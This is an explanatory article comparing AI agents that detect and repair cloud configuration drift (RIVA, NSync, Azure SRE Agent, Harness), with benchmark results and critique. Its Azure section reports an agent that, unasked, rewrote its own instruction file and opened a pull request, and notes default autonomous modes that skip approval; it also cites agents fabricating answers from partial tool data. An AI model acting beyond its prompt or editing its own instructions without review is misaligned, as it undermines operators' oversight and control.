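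At re:Invent, Howard said that his team had fixed and validated the code by October 22, and that by October 28 they had deployed it in every region and the automation was running normally again. He encouraged the audience to focus on the wider lessons rather than the particular bug. As a longer-term measure, AWS is dividing DynamoDB into independent units called cells, each with its own DNS name and DNS management, so that one bad update cannot disable a whole region.

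To test the fix, the team wrote a mathematical model of the system with the help of Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant. They found that the original design was correct, but later code changes had departed from it slightly and introduced the fault. Checking the design at the start would therefore not have found it. This was also a kind of drift, between a program and its design, and comparing DNS records with the latest plan could not have revealed it.

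The engineers then used Amazon Q to compare the model with the code that had been running that night. It found the differences responsible for the fault, along with others that were only simplifications in the model. It had been less accurate with the logs, where it identified a failure at 11:49 PM as the start of the trouble. The deletion a minute earlier had caused that failure, but the finding still helped the engineers narrow their search.

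AWS has since extended this kind of checking. In November 2026, *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) announced a tool that combines language models with automated mathematical reasoning. AWS is applying it to DynamoDB and other critical services. In tests on 22 open-source projects, the tool found more than 800 bugs, including timing faults. Brooker reports that such bugs tend to be concentrated in code that handles errors and failures, which runs rarely but matters most when something else has broken.

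## RIVA: telling real drift from a faulty reading

In the October 2025 outage, Amazon's automation removed healthy machines because its tests gave false results. An AI agent can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose an agent requests a service's logs and gets an empty result. The service may have crashed, or it may have been idle with nothing to record. The program that collects the logs may have stopped, or the agent may have asked for the wrong service. In each case, the agent gets the same empty result and no error message.

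RIVA, a research system from March 2026, is meant to separate real drift from such faulty readings. Abuzakuk and colleagues, most of them at the Swiss university EPFL, give the example of a tool that tests whether a machine called node 1 is reachable by looking up its address in a table and sending a signal there. Drift can break this tool. If a router has since given that address to another device, that device answers, and the agent concludes that node 1 is healthy.

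Agents handle such silent errors badly. In 1,920 trials, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that whether agents noticed a fault depended on whether the tool reported an error. In *RITE* (2026), plausible but wrong values roughly halved agents' success rate on online shopping tasks.

### Two agents and a shared history

RIVA divides the work between two agents. The verifier agent reads the infrastructure code and picks a property to check, such as whether node 1 is reachable. It then looks in a shared history for earlier attempts to check it. If the verifier needs more evidence, it asks the tool generation agent, which chooses a tool the history does not yet list for that property. The tool generation agent runs the tool, corrects the call if it contains a mistake, and records the command, the output and a short interpretation. The verifier can then request another reading or move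 to a different property.

The verifier can judge a property only after the history holds K records, each from a different tool. The operator sets K in advance. With K = 2, the agents might ping node 1 and then send it a message. To check a service's logs, they might run the standard log command and then read the log file directly on the machine. Abuzakuk and colleagues reason that two different tools are unlikely to fail in the same way.

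Abuzakuk and colleagues have the verifier decide by majority vote, and a property without a majority stays unresolved. With K = 2, a majority requires both readings to agree. If the ping fails but the message arrives, RIVA can detect that one reading is wrong but can't identify which. It would need a reading from a third route to outvote a faulty tool.

### The test on AIOpsLab

AIOpsLab is an open-source benchmark from Microsoft Research. It runs applications made up of many small services, introduces faults and gives agents tools to investigate them. Abuzakuk and colleagues used three types of task: detection (whether there is a fault), localization (which component is at fault) and analysis (what caused it). They left out the repair tasks, which the research system STRATUS attempts.

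The researchers compared RIVA, with K = 2, to a single ReAct agent, a standard design that alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Both systems used gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and could take up to 45 steps. To imitate a broken tool, the researchers made either the log tool or the metrics tool (which reports measurements such as processor load) return empty text without an error. They ran each task five times.

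With one faulty tool, the baseline agent averaged 27.3% correct answers and RIVA averaged 50.0%. With all tools working, the baseline averaged 28.0% and RIVA 43.8%. The table gives the scores by task type.

| Task | Baseline, sound tools | Baseline, empty logs | Baseline, empty metrics | RIVA, sound tools | RIVA, empty logs | RIVA, empty metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50.0 | 62.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 100 | 80.0 |
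| Localization | 22.2 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Analysis | 12.5 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| All tasks | 28.0 | 25.9 | 28.6 | 43.8 | 46.7 | 53.3 |

On average, the faulty tools lowered the baseline's performance by less than one percentage point, so RIVA already had most of its lead when every tool worked. This drop is surprisingly small compared with the halving that *RITE* found. The agents in AIOpsLab may have had enough other information to work with.

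Oddly, RIVA also did better with a broken tool than without one, probably by chance. The published percentages are consistent with 7 correct runs out of 16 with working tools, 7 out of 15 with empty logs and 8 out of 15 with empty metrics. One more success with working tools would have raised that score to 50%, the same as the combined score with a faulty tool. RIVA's lead over the baseline with a faulty tool (about 15 out of 30 against 15 out of 55) is harder to attribute to chance, but it still rests on few runs.

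Abuzakuk and colleagues noticed a similar effect in the baseline, whose detection score rose from 50.0% to 62.5% when the logs were empty. They suggest that the agent ignored the empty logs and went straight to the metrics, which are shorter and less confusing. Going straight to the metrics might also have helped RIVA detect faults without logs, but it cannot explain why RIVA's analysis score tripled when the metrics were missing.

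The detection tasks have a more basic weakness. They require a yes-or-no answer, and all 48 problems in the original benchmark contain a fault, so an agent that always answers "yes" gets full marks. An agent that mistakes an empty log for a sign of failure is still marked correct, although RIVA is supposed to prevent exactly this confusion. When *AIOpsLab* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, added two cases without a fault, most agents raised false alarms. The newer benchmark *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) also grades the evidence an agent collects.

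Localization is a better test because the agent has to name the component at fault. RIVA's localization score fell from 40.0% to 20.0% when either tool was faulty. Abuzakuk and colleagues claim that RIVA with a faulty tool always does at least as well as the baseline with working tools. That is wrong for localization, where the baseline scored 22.2%, though the difference is tiny and could easily be chance.

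The RIVA paper traces the drop to the tool generation agent. When the agent has a service's name wrong, it searches for the right one but does not record the search in the shared history, so the next request may repeat the search, with another chance of error. Recording these searches would be a simple improvement.

RIVA also scores low compared with other agents. On AIOpsLab's *Leaderboard*, a ReAct agent using the much older GPT-4 scores 76.9% on detection and 53.9% on localization, both higher than RIVA with sound tools. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested agents with stronger models on 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and a similar benchmark. Three of the four combinations of agent and model diagnosed 71% to 77% of the problems correctly when there were no unrelated disturbances. These comparisons are rough because the runs and scoring methods differ. Clark and colleagues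 also say that AIOpsLab marks some correct answers as wrong because it requires an exact match with a label. Still, RIVA's advantage might shrink with a stronger model, and its findings are not reliable enough for a repair program to act on when it names the wrong component in most localization tasks.

### The effect of K and the cost

Changing K helps to show where RIVA's advantage comes from. Average accuracy was as follows:

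| System | Sound tools | Empty logs | Empty metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even when every tool works, RIVA's improvement seems to come more from the second reading than from the division of labor. Abuzakuk and colleagues credit most of this improvement to the division of labor, which lets the verifier concentrate on interpreting results while the other agent deals with failed calls. But RIVA with K = 1 has the same two agents and does no better than the baseline. The second reading may keep the verifier from settling on an explanation too early. Clark and colleagues found that all the agents they tested did this, taking the first plausible anomaly for the fault they were looking for.

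With K = 3, RIVA answered nothing correctly. The tool generation agent usually could not find a third tool for the same property and kept trying, and 77% of runs reached the 45-step limit. The experiment therefore never tested a vote between two sound tools and a faulty one. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited choice of tools in AIOpsLab. However, Microsoft's article *AIOpsLab* lists a shell among the benchmark's tools, and an agent can use it to run arbitrary commands. Part of the problem may be that RIVA requires a different tool each time, when a different command might be enough. The researchers suggest letting RIVA continue with lower confidence when it runs out of ways to check a property, or choosing K separately for each property.

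Requiring two readings did not make RIVA slower. When the tools worked, it never needed more than 17 steps, while a third of the baseline's runs used all 45. It used at most 38,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) on a task, compared with 78,000 for the baseline. With a faulty tool, those maximums rose to 50,000 and 90,000. RIVA then used more tokens than the baseline on many tasks because it generated extra commands to get around the fault, but it avoided the baseline's longest runs and highest token counts.

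### When both readings are wrong

Cross-checking is most useful when the tools fail independently. Suppose each of two routes misleads the agent 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both mislead it in only 1% of cases:

`0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01`

Now suppose that a shared cause misleads both routes in 5% of cases, and that in the other 95% each route still fails independently 10% of the time. Both then mislead the agent in about 6% of cases:

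`0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0595`

If each route's 10% already includes the shared 5%, the result is 5.3%. Either way, joint failures are more than five times as common as they would be if the routes were independent. Adding a third route hardly helps, because the shared cause keeps joint failures at 5% or above. If all three routes were independent, joint failures would fall to 0.1%.

This matters because most properties have usually not drifted. Suppose RIVA checks 1,000 properties, of which 20 have drifted, and a misleading reading always gives the wrong answer. With independent routes, both readings would show drift for about 16 properties that had drifted and 10 that had not. With the added shared cause, both would show drift for about 15 that had drifted and 58 that had not, so most of the confirmed drift would be false.

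Shared causes are easy to find, even in RIVA's own examples. If the ping tool and the message tool look up node 1 in the same outdated table, both will reach the wrong device and report success. In AIOpsLab, separate programs collect the logs, metrics and traces (records of a request's path through the services), which helps keep these sources independent. But according to Microsoft, every tool call passes through one central program, the orchestrator, so a fault there could affect them all. An agent with the wrong service name may also use it in both calls.

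The agents are another source of shared error, because the same language model interprets every reading before the verifier counts the votes. If the model misunderstands what a setting means, it may misread two accurate outputs in the same way. Abuzakuk and colleagues broke only one tool at a time, so their experiment could not test the assumption RIVA depends on, that two routes rarely fail together.

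### Readings that are only partly wrong

The researchers also tested only empty text, which is easier to distrust than a plausible but incomplete answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents a misleading partial result, a valid but empty result or an explicit refusal at the same point in a task. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with empty results and 16.0% with refusals. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue, when the true total was 48,750.

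The agents rarely questioned incomplete or garbled data. In 91% of the runs where such a fault occurred, they repeated the call at most once. Repeating it would have helped little, because the experiment was set up to return degraded data again. RIVA's rule that each reading must come from a different tool seems well suited to this problem, since a second tool might return the missing rows and expose the disagreement. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest testing partly valid outputs, such as outdated metrics, next.

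Checking an answer against the output that produced it is less effective. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that did this, and it reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% across all faults. For partial data, the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. If an agent receives half the rows and sums them correctly, the answer matches the output, so the monitor has no error to flag.

An agent that notices a problem must also be allowed to leave a question unanswered. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found that agents often gave a number even after a warning that the data was suspect. A short instruction allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. RIVA's unresolved category gives the verifier a similar option. In a system that also made repairs, an unresolved result could be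 a reason to leave the setting alone and ask a person.

RIVA doesn't repair anything, and it treats the infrastructure code as correct. If an engineer has opened port 22 by hand, RIVA could list the firewall rules and then try to connect. If both checks showed the port open, RIVA would have good evidence that it was and would report a violation of the code, whether the engineer had forgotten to close it or still needed it to end an outage.

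## NSync: rewriting the code to match the changed system

NSync, which Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan and AWS presented in October 2025, treats the live state as correct, the opposite of RIVA's assumption. When the system drifts, an AI agent rewrites the code to match it.

The case for adopting drift depends on why engineers bypass the code. Yang and colleagues heard three main reasons in interviews at a cloud provider. During an incident, engineers run repair scripts that change the cloud directly, because that is faster than using Terraform. When tuning performance, they try many settings, and clicking a button is easier than editing and deploying code for each trial. When debugging a live system, they switch on extra logging or build a temporary dashboard. These changes become drift if nobody copies them into the code afterward.

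These reasons do not all favor adopting the change. A team will usually want to keep a setting it has tuned, but debugging logs are often temporary, and an emergency fix could be temporary or worth keeping.

### Resources that Terraform does not track

Adopting drift by hand is hard partly because Terraform misses some of it. If an engineer creates a server in the web console, neither the code nor the state file lists it, so `plan` doesn't show it. Someone has to find it by searching tickets, scripts and logs. Commercial tools such as Firefly and env0 scan the whole cloud account instead, but this takes constant requests to the provider, and a change can go unnoticed until the next scan.

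HashiCorp has since narrowed this gap. In the same month that NSync appeared, HashiCorp (2025) released a test version of Terraform with a new command, `terraform query`. The user names a resource type, and Terraform lists the existing resources of that type that it does not manage (HashiCorp, *Import existing resources in bulk*). It can also generate code for them. However, the user has to know which types to name, and the command does not support every type.

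NSync finds new resources in the cloud provider's log of calls to its application programming interface (API). On AWS, CloudTrail keeps this log. Terraform, the web console and engineers' scripts all change the cloud by calling the API, so the log covers both edits to existing resources and the creation of new ones, whichever tool the engineer used.

### From the API log to a patch

NSync turns the log into a code change in four steps:

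1. **Clean.** NSync drops calls that only read information. If a program retried a call, NSync keeps only the final success. It also removes details such as timestamps and request numbers.
2. **Label.** A language model labels each remaining call as create, delete, update, attach or detach, and notes which resource it affected. The names of the calls can mislead. `CreateTags` sounds like a creation but updates an existing resource, while `RunInstances` creates a new server.
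3. **Reduce.** NSync groups the labels by resource and works out which changes lasted. It cannot rely on the order of the log, because CloudTrail sometimes delivers events out of sequence.
4. **Patch.** An agent edits the code to include the lasting changes, then tests its edits with read-only tools.

Suppose an engineer is fixing the failed web server from the port 22 example. The engineer starts a temporary test server, creates a log group (a place to store logs) and opens the port. The identifiers below are invented.

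| Call in the log | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `DescribeInstances` | None | Dropped, because it only reads |
| `RunInstances`, server i-111 | Create server i-111 | No lasting change, because the engineer later deleted the server |
| `CreateTags`, server i-111 | Update server i-111 | Dropped with the server |
| `CreateLogGroup`, web-debug | Create log group web-debug | Kept |
| `PutRetentionPolicy`, web-debug | Update log group web-debug | Dropped, because the creation already covers it |
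| `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress`, sg-333 (fails) | None | Dropped, because a retry succeeded |
| `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress`, sg-333 (succeeds) | Update security group sg-333 | Kept |
| `TerminateInstances`, server i-111 | Delete server i-111 | No edit needed, because the code never listed the server |

NSync has reduced the eight calls to two lasting changes. It can drop the log group's retention setting at this stage because the agent can look up the current value later. The patch adds port 22 to the firewall rules and adds the log group to the code, with an import instruction so that Terraform manages the existing group instead of creating a second one.

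The reduction errs on the side of keeping too much. If the engineer had closed port 22 again before NSync ran, the log would contain two updates to the same security group, and NSync would still pass an update to the agent, which should then find that the code already matches the live firewall.

The last step is harder than ordinary programming because the agent cannot test its patch by running it, which would change the live infrastructure. `plan` is safe to run, but it treats the existing code as correct, so it lists steps for undoing the changes that the agent is supposed to keep. Its output also contains a lot of irrelevant detail.

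Yang and colleagues therefore built two tools for the agent. `drift_report` narrows the comparison to the resources that have drifted and gives their locations in the code. `self_critique` lists all the edits so far and makes the agent explain why each is necessary, which helps catch edits that stray from the task. The agent keeps patching and comparing until it judges the job complete.

### The test on 372 planted changes

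To test NSync, the researchers needed drift with a known correct answer. They selected 90 suitable scripts from 763 that AWS had published for common maintenance tasks, then added some changes of their own. For each change, a language model wrote a modified version of a project's Terraform code. The researchers kept the version only if they could deploy it and return to the original.

They then deployed the original code from one directory and the modified code from another, both to the same cloud resources. This left the original code out of date, as if someone had changed the cloud by hand. NSync received the original code and the API log. A patch passed if `plan`, run against the known correct state, proposed no changes except imports of new resources.

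The evaluation compared NSync with a plain agent that could edit files and run commands but lacked NSync's special tools. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and attempted every scenario three times. In the table, pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@3 is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Project | Resources | Scenarios | Plain agent, pass@1 | NSync, pass@1 | Plain agent, pass@3 | NSync, pass@3 |
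|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lab12 (networking) | 47 | 96 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| flask (web service) | 74 | 94 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| ssm3 (server patching) | 66 | 103 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| live-score (sports scores) | 193 | 61 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| mega-mesh (large network) | 1,930 | 18 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Overall | | 372 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

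These figures are for the full system, which keeps notes from earlier repairs. Without the notes, NSync scored 0.76 on pass@1 and 0.95 on pass@3. The full system also used about a third fewer tokens than the plain agent.

NSync's lead is large and appears in every project, but the test was easier than real work in some ways. In 127 of the 372 scenarios, the researchers made a change and then reversed it, so the code needed no edits. Including these cases is sensible because they are common in real logs, but an agent that never edited anything would have passed about a third of the test, and Yang and colleagues do not report the scores for these cases separately. The researchers also made all the changes with Terraform, so the logs lack the false starts of an engineer working through a web console. They left out changes they could not reverse, such as enlarging a disk.

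### What pass@3 hides

Software researchers often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of `k` attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability `p`, independently of the others, then:

`pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k`

For `p = 0.80` and three attempts, this gives `1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992`. NSync's measured score was slightly lower, at 0.97, because scenarios differ in difficulty and the agent fails some of them every time. The gap is much larger for the plain agent. With `p = 0.49` the formula gives 0.87, but the agent reached only 0.71. It failed 29% of scenarios on all three attempts, so more retries would help it less than its pass@1 score suggests.

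Researchers usually estimate the measure from a larger set of attempts. If `c` of `n` attempts succeed, the estimate is:

`pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)`

Here `C(a, b)` is the number of ways to choose `b` items from `a`, so the fraction is the chance that all `k` chosen attempts are failures. This method comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which found that putting a measured success rate into the simpler formula gives estimates that are consistently too low. If one of NSync's three attempts at a scenario succeeded, this method gives a pass@1 of one-third and a pass@3 of 1.

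In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026) objects that a large enough `k` makes almost anything look good. A 20-sided die that passes only on a 20 has a pass@100 of 99.4%, though it fails on 95% of rolls. He accepts the measure for simple tasks where a reliable evaluator can identify the successes without human help.

The benchmark had such an evaluator because the researchers knew the correct answer, but a team using NSync would not have one. The team could run `plan` on each of three patches and find most wrong settings, but `plan` would not show that a patch had left out a newly created server. Pass@1 is therefore a better guide to unattended use, and by that measure one patch in five was wrong.

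A stricter measure, *pass^k*, is the probability that all `k` attempts succeed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends it where users need consistent results, and gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which succeeds in all three attempts only about 42% of the time. Yang and colleagues do not report this measure, but their other scores give a range for it. If both scores come from the same three runs, NSync averaged 2.4 successes per scenario and succeeded at least once in 97% of scenarios, so all three attempts succeeded in between 46% and 72% of them.

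### Where the accuracy comes from

The researchers removed parts of NSync one at a time and repeated the test on the live-score project:

| Version | Pass@3 |
|---|---|
| Full NSync | 0.98 |
| Without labeling and reducing the log | 0.98 |
| Without notes from earlier repairs | 0.93 |
| Without `self_critique` | 0.81 |
| Without `drift_report` | 0.60 |
| Plain agent | 0.57 |

Labeling and reducing the log, the most elaborate part of the design, did not change accuracy here but cut token use by 23%. Most of the accuracy depended on `drift_report`. Without it, NSync was barely better than the plain agent.

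The plain agent's failures help explain NSync's lead. The agent relied on the output of `plan`, which was so long that it filled the context window, and the agent lost useful details when it had to summarize. It also sometimes concluded that it should fix the drift by applying the existing code, which would have undone the change. The benchmark always counts that as a mistake, although it would be the right repair for a forgotten debugging port. NSync's lead may therefore come partly from being designed to always change the code to match the system.

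NSync's remaining failures mostly involved imports. Terraform requires a different identifier format for each type of resource, and in one case the agent put two parts of an identifier in the wrong order and never found the right order. Yang and colleagues suggest giving the agent the correct format for each type, which seems like an easy fix.

In a test with 190 changes in one log, the model needed more retries when it labeled more than 40 calls at a time, and its accuracy fell sharply above 140 calls per batch. NSync uses batches of 40. It accepts a batch once the number of labels matches the number of calls, so it can catch missing labels but not wrong ones.

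### When the change was a mistake or an attack

NSync's main limit is that `drift_report` treats every detected change as one that belongs in the code. Yang and colleagues state this assumption and recognize that engineers should revert some drift, but they leave it to future work to determine which changes to keep.

Suppose an intruder steals an engineer's credentials, opens port 22 to the internet and creates a new administrator account. NSync would label these changes as an update and a creation, find that both had lasted, and write both into the code. Before the patch, the next Terraform `apply` would have closed the port, provided the code manages the full list of firewall rules. If a security engineer closes the port by hand after the patch, the next `apply` will reopen it because the code now specifies an open port.

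In one of the hand-made flask scenarios, someone mistakenly deletes the database table that holds an application's music data while the application still depends on it. The patch that the benchmark counts as correct deletes the table from the code too. If the code had stayed the same, `apply` would at least have created an empty replacement. Two of the live-score scenarios remove authentication from a notification service, which lets anyone on the internet call it, and the agent again passes by writing the change into the code. These cases fairly test whether an agent copies changes accurately, but not whether it would recognize a change that nobody should keep.

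The first half of Yang and colleagues' method, which they call "intent identification", establishes what changed but not why. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the log cannot fully show the reason for a change, because the person or program making it knows its purpose but the cloud provider receives only a series of separate API calls.

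Still, the log contains more evidence than NSync uses. CloudTrail records when and where each request was made, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents*, and AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes fields for the caller's identity and credentials. NSync discards timestamps and account details as noise, and its labels have no field for the caller. An agent deciding whether to revert or adopt a change could use these details, though they would help more with forgotten changes than with attacks, because an intruder using stolen credentials looks like the engineer who owns them.

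Li and colleagues propose recording the purpose of a change when it happens. Their system, CloudWeaver, sits between users and the cloud provider and keeps a history of who changed each resource and why. In their example, two AI agents are working on the same virtual machine. One is trying to destroy it permanently, while the other is trying to destroy it and create a replacement. If both keep retrying, the order of their calls determines whether a machine exists at the end. NSync would presumably write that accidental outcome into the code. CloudWeaver is meant to detect the conflict before either agent acts, but it is at an early stage, with results from one Azure workload.

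They also point out that NSync acts only after the code and the cloud have diverged, so an unrelated `apply` can still undo an emergency fix before NSync adds it to the code.

Some unwanted changes are easier to keep out of the code. An autoscaler changes the number of servers all day, and copying its latest number into the code would be pointless. Bhagvanthakur's tfdrift lets a team list expected drift like this, which the tool then ignores. In his test, using the list reduced alerts for serious changes from 17 to 12, and the tool missed no more of the security changes than before. Yang and colleagues don't describe such a list for NSync, though adding one would be simple.

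A written policy can also catch some dangerous changes, because it does not depend on the live state. For example, a rule against remote login from the whole internet would flag the intruder's port even after NSync had added it to the code. HashiCorp's hosted service can now check resources found by `terraform query` against such policies before anyone imports them. The results are only advisory at that stage, and HashiCorp warns that missing data can make a policy check inconclusive.

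The remaining cases need a person or a better-informed agent. Mamgain's *Autonomous Reconciliation of Cloud Configuration Drift into Infrastructure as Code* outlines a similar agent that can submit its code as a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues review before it takes effect. The edit alone would show a reviewer that port 22 was about to become part of the official configuration, but not who opened the port or whether they still need it.

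### The agent's notes as a second record

After a successful repair, NSync's agent can add lessons to a text file called a knowledge base, which it consults in later repairs of the same project. The file covers repair methods, common patterns of drift and the project's conventions, such as how the team names its resources. The agent decides when to add a lesson and can edit or remove old ones.

Most of the published examples are harmless technical tips. One is that the setting for disabling a scheduled rule has a different name in Terraform than in Amazon's API. Another is to remove the deletion waiting period from an imported encryption key "if it causes drift". That may well be right for this setting, but it shows that the agent measures success by whether the drift is gone. A lesson to remove whatever causes drift would be dangerous if the agent applied it to a security setting.

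The notes helped modestly, raising overall pass@1 from 0.76 to 0.80, but results varied between runs, from 0.69 to 0.81 without notes and from 0.73 to 0.86 with them. On the flask project, pass@1 was lower with notes (0.65) than without (0.70). Overall variation was the same with and without notes, and three of the five projects became less consistent, so the figures do not support Yang and colleagues' claim that learning made the results more consistent.

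NSync saves lessons only from successful repairs, to avoid spreading errors. Outside the benchmark, there is no known correct answer to check against, so the agent has to judge success mainly by whether the code matches the cloud. By that test, updating the code to include a port opened by an intruder would count as a success. If the agent then saved a lesson that this project allows remote login from anywhere, it might treat the next open port as normal. A team that later found and reverted the first change in the code could easily overlook the saved lesson.

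Studies of other agents suggest that such errors spread. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent copies a faulty record from its memory, then stores the result as a new example for later tasks. When the researchers put errors into a driving agent's initial memory, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites earlier work in which the evaluator's mistakes put false lessons into an agent's memory.

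Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that deleting a faulty rule may not be enough, because the rule has already affected what the agent did, and the agent may derive it again from the record of those actions. They compared several kinds of memory on household, shopping and science tasks, using three language models. Averaged over the nine combinations of task type and model, agents succeeded on about 41% of tasks with no memory, 49% with stored rules and 54% with raw records of past attempts. The best design reached 60%. It kept the raw records, wrote new guidance for a task when that seemed useful, and discarded the guidance afterward.

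For NSync, the equivalent would be to keep past API logs and approved patches and work out the lessons again for each repair. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can still return through the records. But a team could trace a bad repair to a specific log and patch, which is harder with a one-line note that the agent wrote for itself. If a team does keep such notes, it has reason to review changes to them as it does code changes, since both affect what the agent later writes into the baseline.

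## Azure SRE Agent and Harness: choosing whether to revert a change or keep it

NSync adopts every lasting change it finds, while a reconciliation loop reverts every difference. Two commercial AI agents handle this choice differently. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates each change and recommends what to do about it. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) The remediation agent from Harness, a company that sells software delivery tools, writes the code that would adopt a change and leaves the decision to a person. Nearly all public information about how they handle drift comes from the vendors, and no outside group appears to have tested how often either product leads to the right repair.

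### A staged incident on Azure

Microsoft made Azure SRE Agent generally available in March 2026. A month later, Suri, who works at Microsoft, demonstrated it on Terraform drift in *Event-Driven IaC Operations with Azure SRE Agent* (2026). Suri set up a small web application with a bug. Requests to `/api/data` started a slow sorting routine that blocked the rest of the program, so responses took 25 to 58 seconds under load.

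In the scenario, an on-call engineer responded by changing three settings outside Terraform, and nobody updated the code. The engineer added two tags marking the change as manual, and lowered the minimum version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, from 1.2 to 1.0 while troubleshooting. The engineer then moved the application from Azure's B1 plan to the more expensive S1.

The next morning a scheduled `plan` detected the drift, and HashiCorp's hosted Terraform service sent a notice that started the agent. The agent had a prompt with seven steps and a "skill", a text file of instructions for analyzing drift. It compared the code with the live settings, then looked for an explanation in three places:

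- Activity Log, Azure's record of operations, showed that one account had made all the changes at about 23:19 UTC. The account was Suri's own.
- Application Insights, a monitoring service, showed that 40 of 41 requests had been slow, with an average of about 26 seconds for `/api/data`.
- The source code repository did not contain `/api/data` at all, so the running program differed from the code that was supposed to describe it.

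The agent gave different advice for each change.

| Change | Agent's rating | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tags added | Benign | Revert at any time | The tags do not affect how the application works |
| TLS 1.2 lowered to 1.0 | Risky | Revert immediately | The old version has known weaknesses, and the change has nothing to do with the slow responses |
| Plan changed from B1 to S1 | Critical | Do not revert until someone fixes the code | Going back to B1 could make the slow responses worse |

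An ordinary `apply` would have undone the upgrade along with everything else, while NSync would have written TLS 1.0 into the code. But the agent only advised leaving the upgrade alone for now. The code still specified B1, so the next unrelated `apply` would have moved the application back to B1.

The case for keeping S1 is also weaker than it looks. Microsoft lists both B1 and S1 with one processor core and 1.75 GB of memory (B1 in *Azure App Service on Linux pricing*, and S1 in *Azure App Service on Linux*, the price list for older plans), although Suri writes that S1 has more computing power. S1's higher price, about $73 a month instead of $13, pays for more storage and features such as automatic scaling. Suri reports that the upgrade reduced delays but gives no separate measurements from before and after it, and the average that the agent found is within the range Suri gives for B1. Going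 back to B1 would therefore probably not have caused the outage that the agent warned about, though following its advice to keep S1 cost only about $60 a month more.

It is also unclear how much of the advice came from the agent rather than its instructions. Suri says the skill file already contained a rule never to revert critical drift that is helping with an incident, but later lists the lack of such a warning among the gaps the agent found in the file. Either way, the prompt had told the agent to look for related incidents and consider the context.

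### What the agent can do without approval

After the investigation, without Suri asking, the agent reviewed its own work, listed five gaps in the skill file, rewrote the file and opened a pull request. The pull request contained the new skill file and an edit to the application that capped delays and added a time limit. Suri presents this edit as a fix for the root cause, but the agent had already found that the repository did not contain `/api/data`, so the edit could hardly have removed the code that was blocking requests.

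The change to the skill file is more important, because the agent uses that file to decide what to do about drift. The additions, such as checking who made a change, seem sensible. However, Suri says the agent improves from one investigation to the next "without human intervention", which suggests that new instructions could take effect before anyone has reviewed them. A wrong lesson could then affect later repairs, which is also a risk with the notes that NSync's agent keeps.

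The agent's permissions and mode determine what it can do to live systems. Microsoft says the agent can run any Azure command-line command that its account has permission to run. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure infrastructure, and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and reports it afterward. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, new agents start in Review mode, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. Microsoft's *Tutorial* shows that HTTP triggers, the web addresses that other programs call to start the agent, also default to Autonomous. Terraform called one of these triggers in the demonstration.

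A team could therefore create an agent in Review mode, add a drift trigger with the default settings, and end up with an agent that can alter production without asking. If the agent's account has write access, the only safeguard would then be the prompt's instruction to recommend a repair instead of making one. Suri does not say which mode the demonstration used, but the agent went beyond its prompt twice.

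Review mode might not have prevented either of those extra actions. It requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send emails and post messages without approval, and presumably also edit its skill file or open a pull request. Administrators can set stricter rules for individual tools, as Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* explains. An "ask" rule makes the agent wait for approval only in Review mode, because in Autonomous mode the system approves the action automatically. A "deny" rule blocks a tool in both modes unless an administrator has added a script that overrides it. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts.

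### Harness and the choice between two pull requests

Harness gives its agent much less freedom. According to Harness' *IaCM Remediation Agent*, a person selects a drifted resource and clicks "Apply with agent". The agent then opens a pull request that changes the code to match the live system. It does not merge the pull request or change the infrastructure. To revert the drift instead, the user leaves the pull request unmerged and runs the existing code.

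The agent would propose adding port 22, which was opened by hand, to the firewall rules. Harness warns users to review network ranges, access rules and encryption settings before merging, because merging makes the drifted value official. But its documentation does not describe the agent searching for why a change was made, so the reviewer has to look for the reason separately.

Two details could confuse that reviewer. Harness marks a finding as "Applied" as soon as the pull request exists, before anyone merges it. If the team also uses Harness to find savings, the agent can combine a drift repair and a cost recommendation for the same resource in one pull request. The drift repair only records what is already running, but a recommendation to use a smaller server will change the live system the next time someone runs the code.

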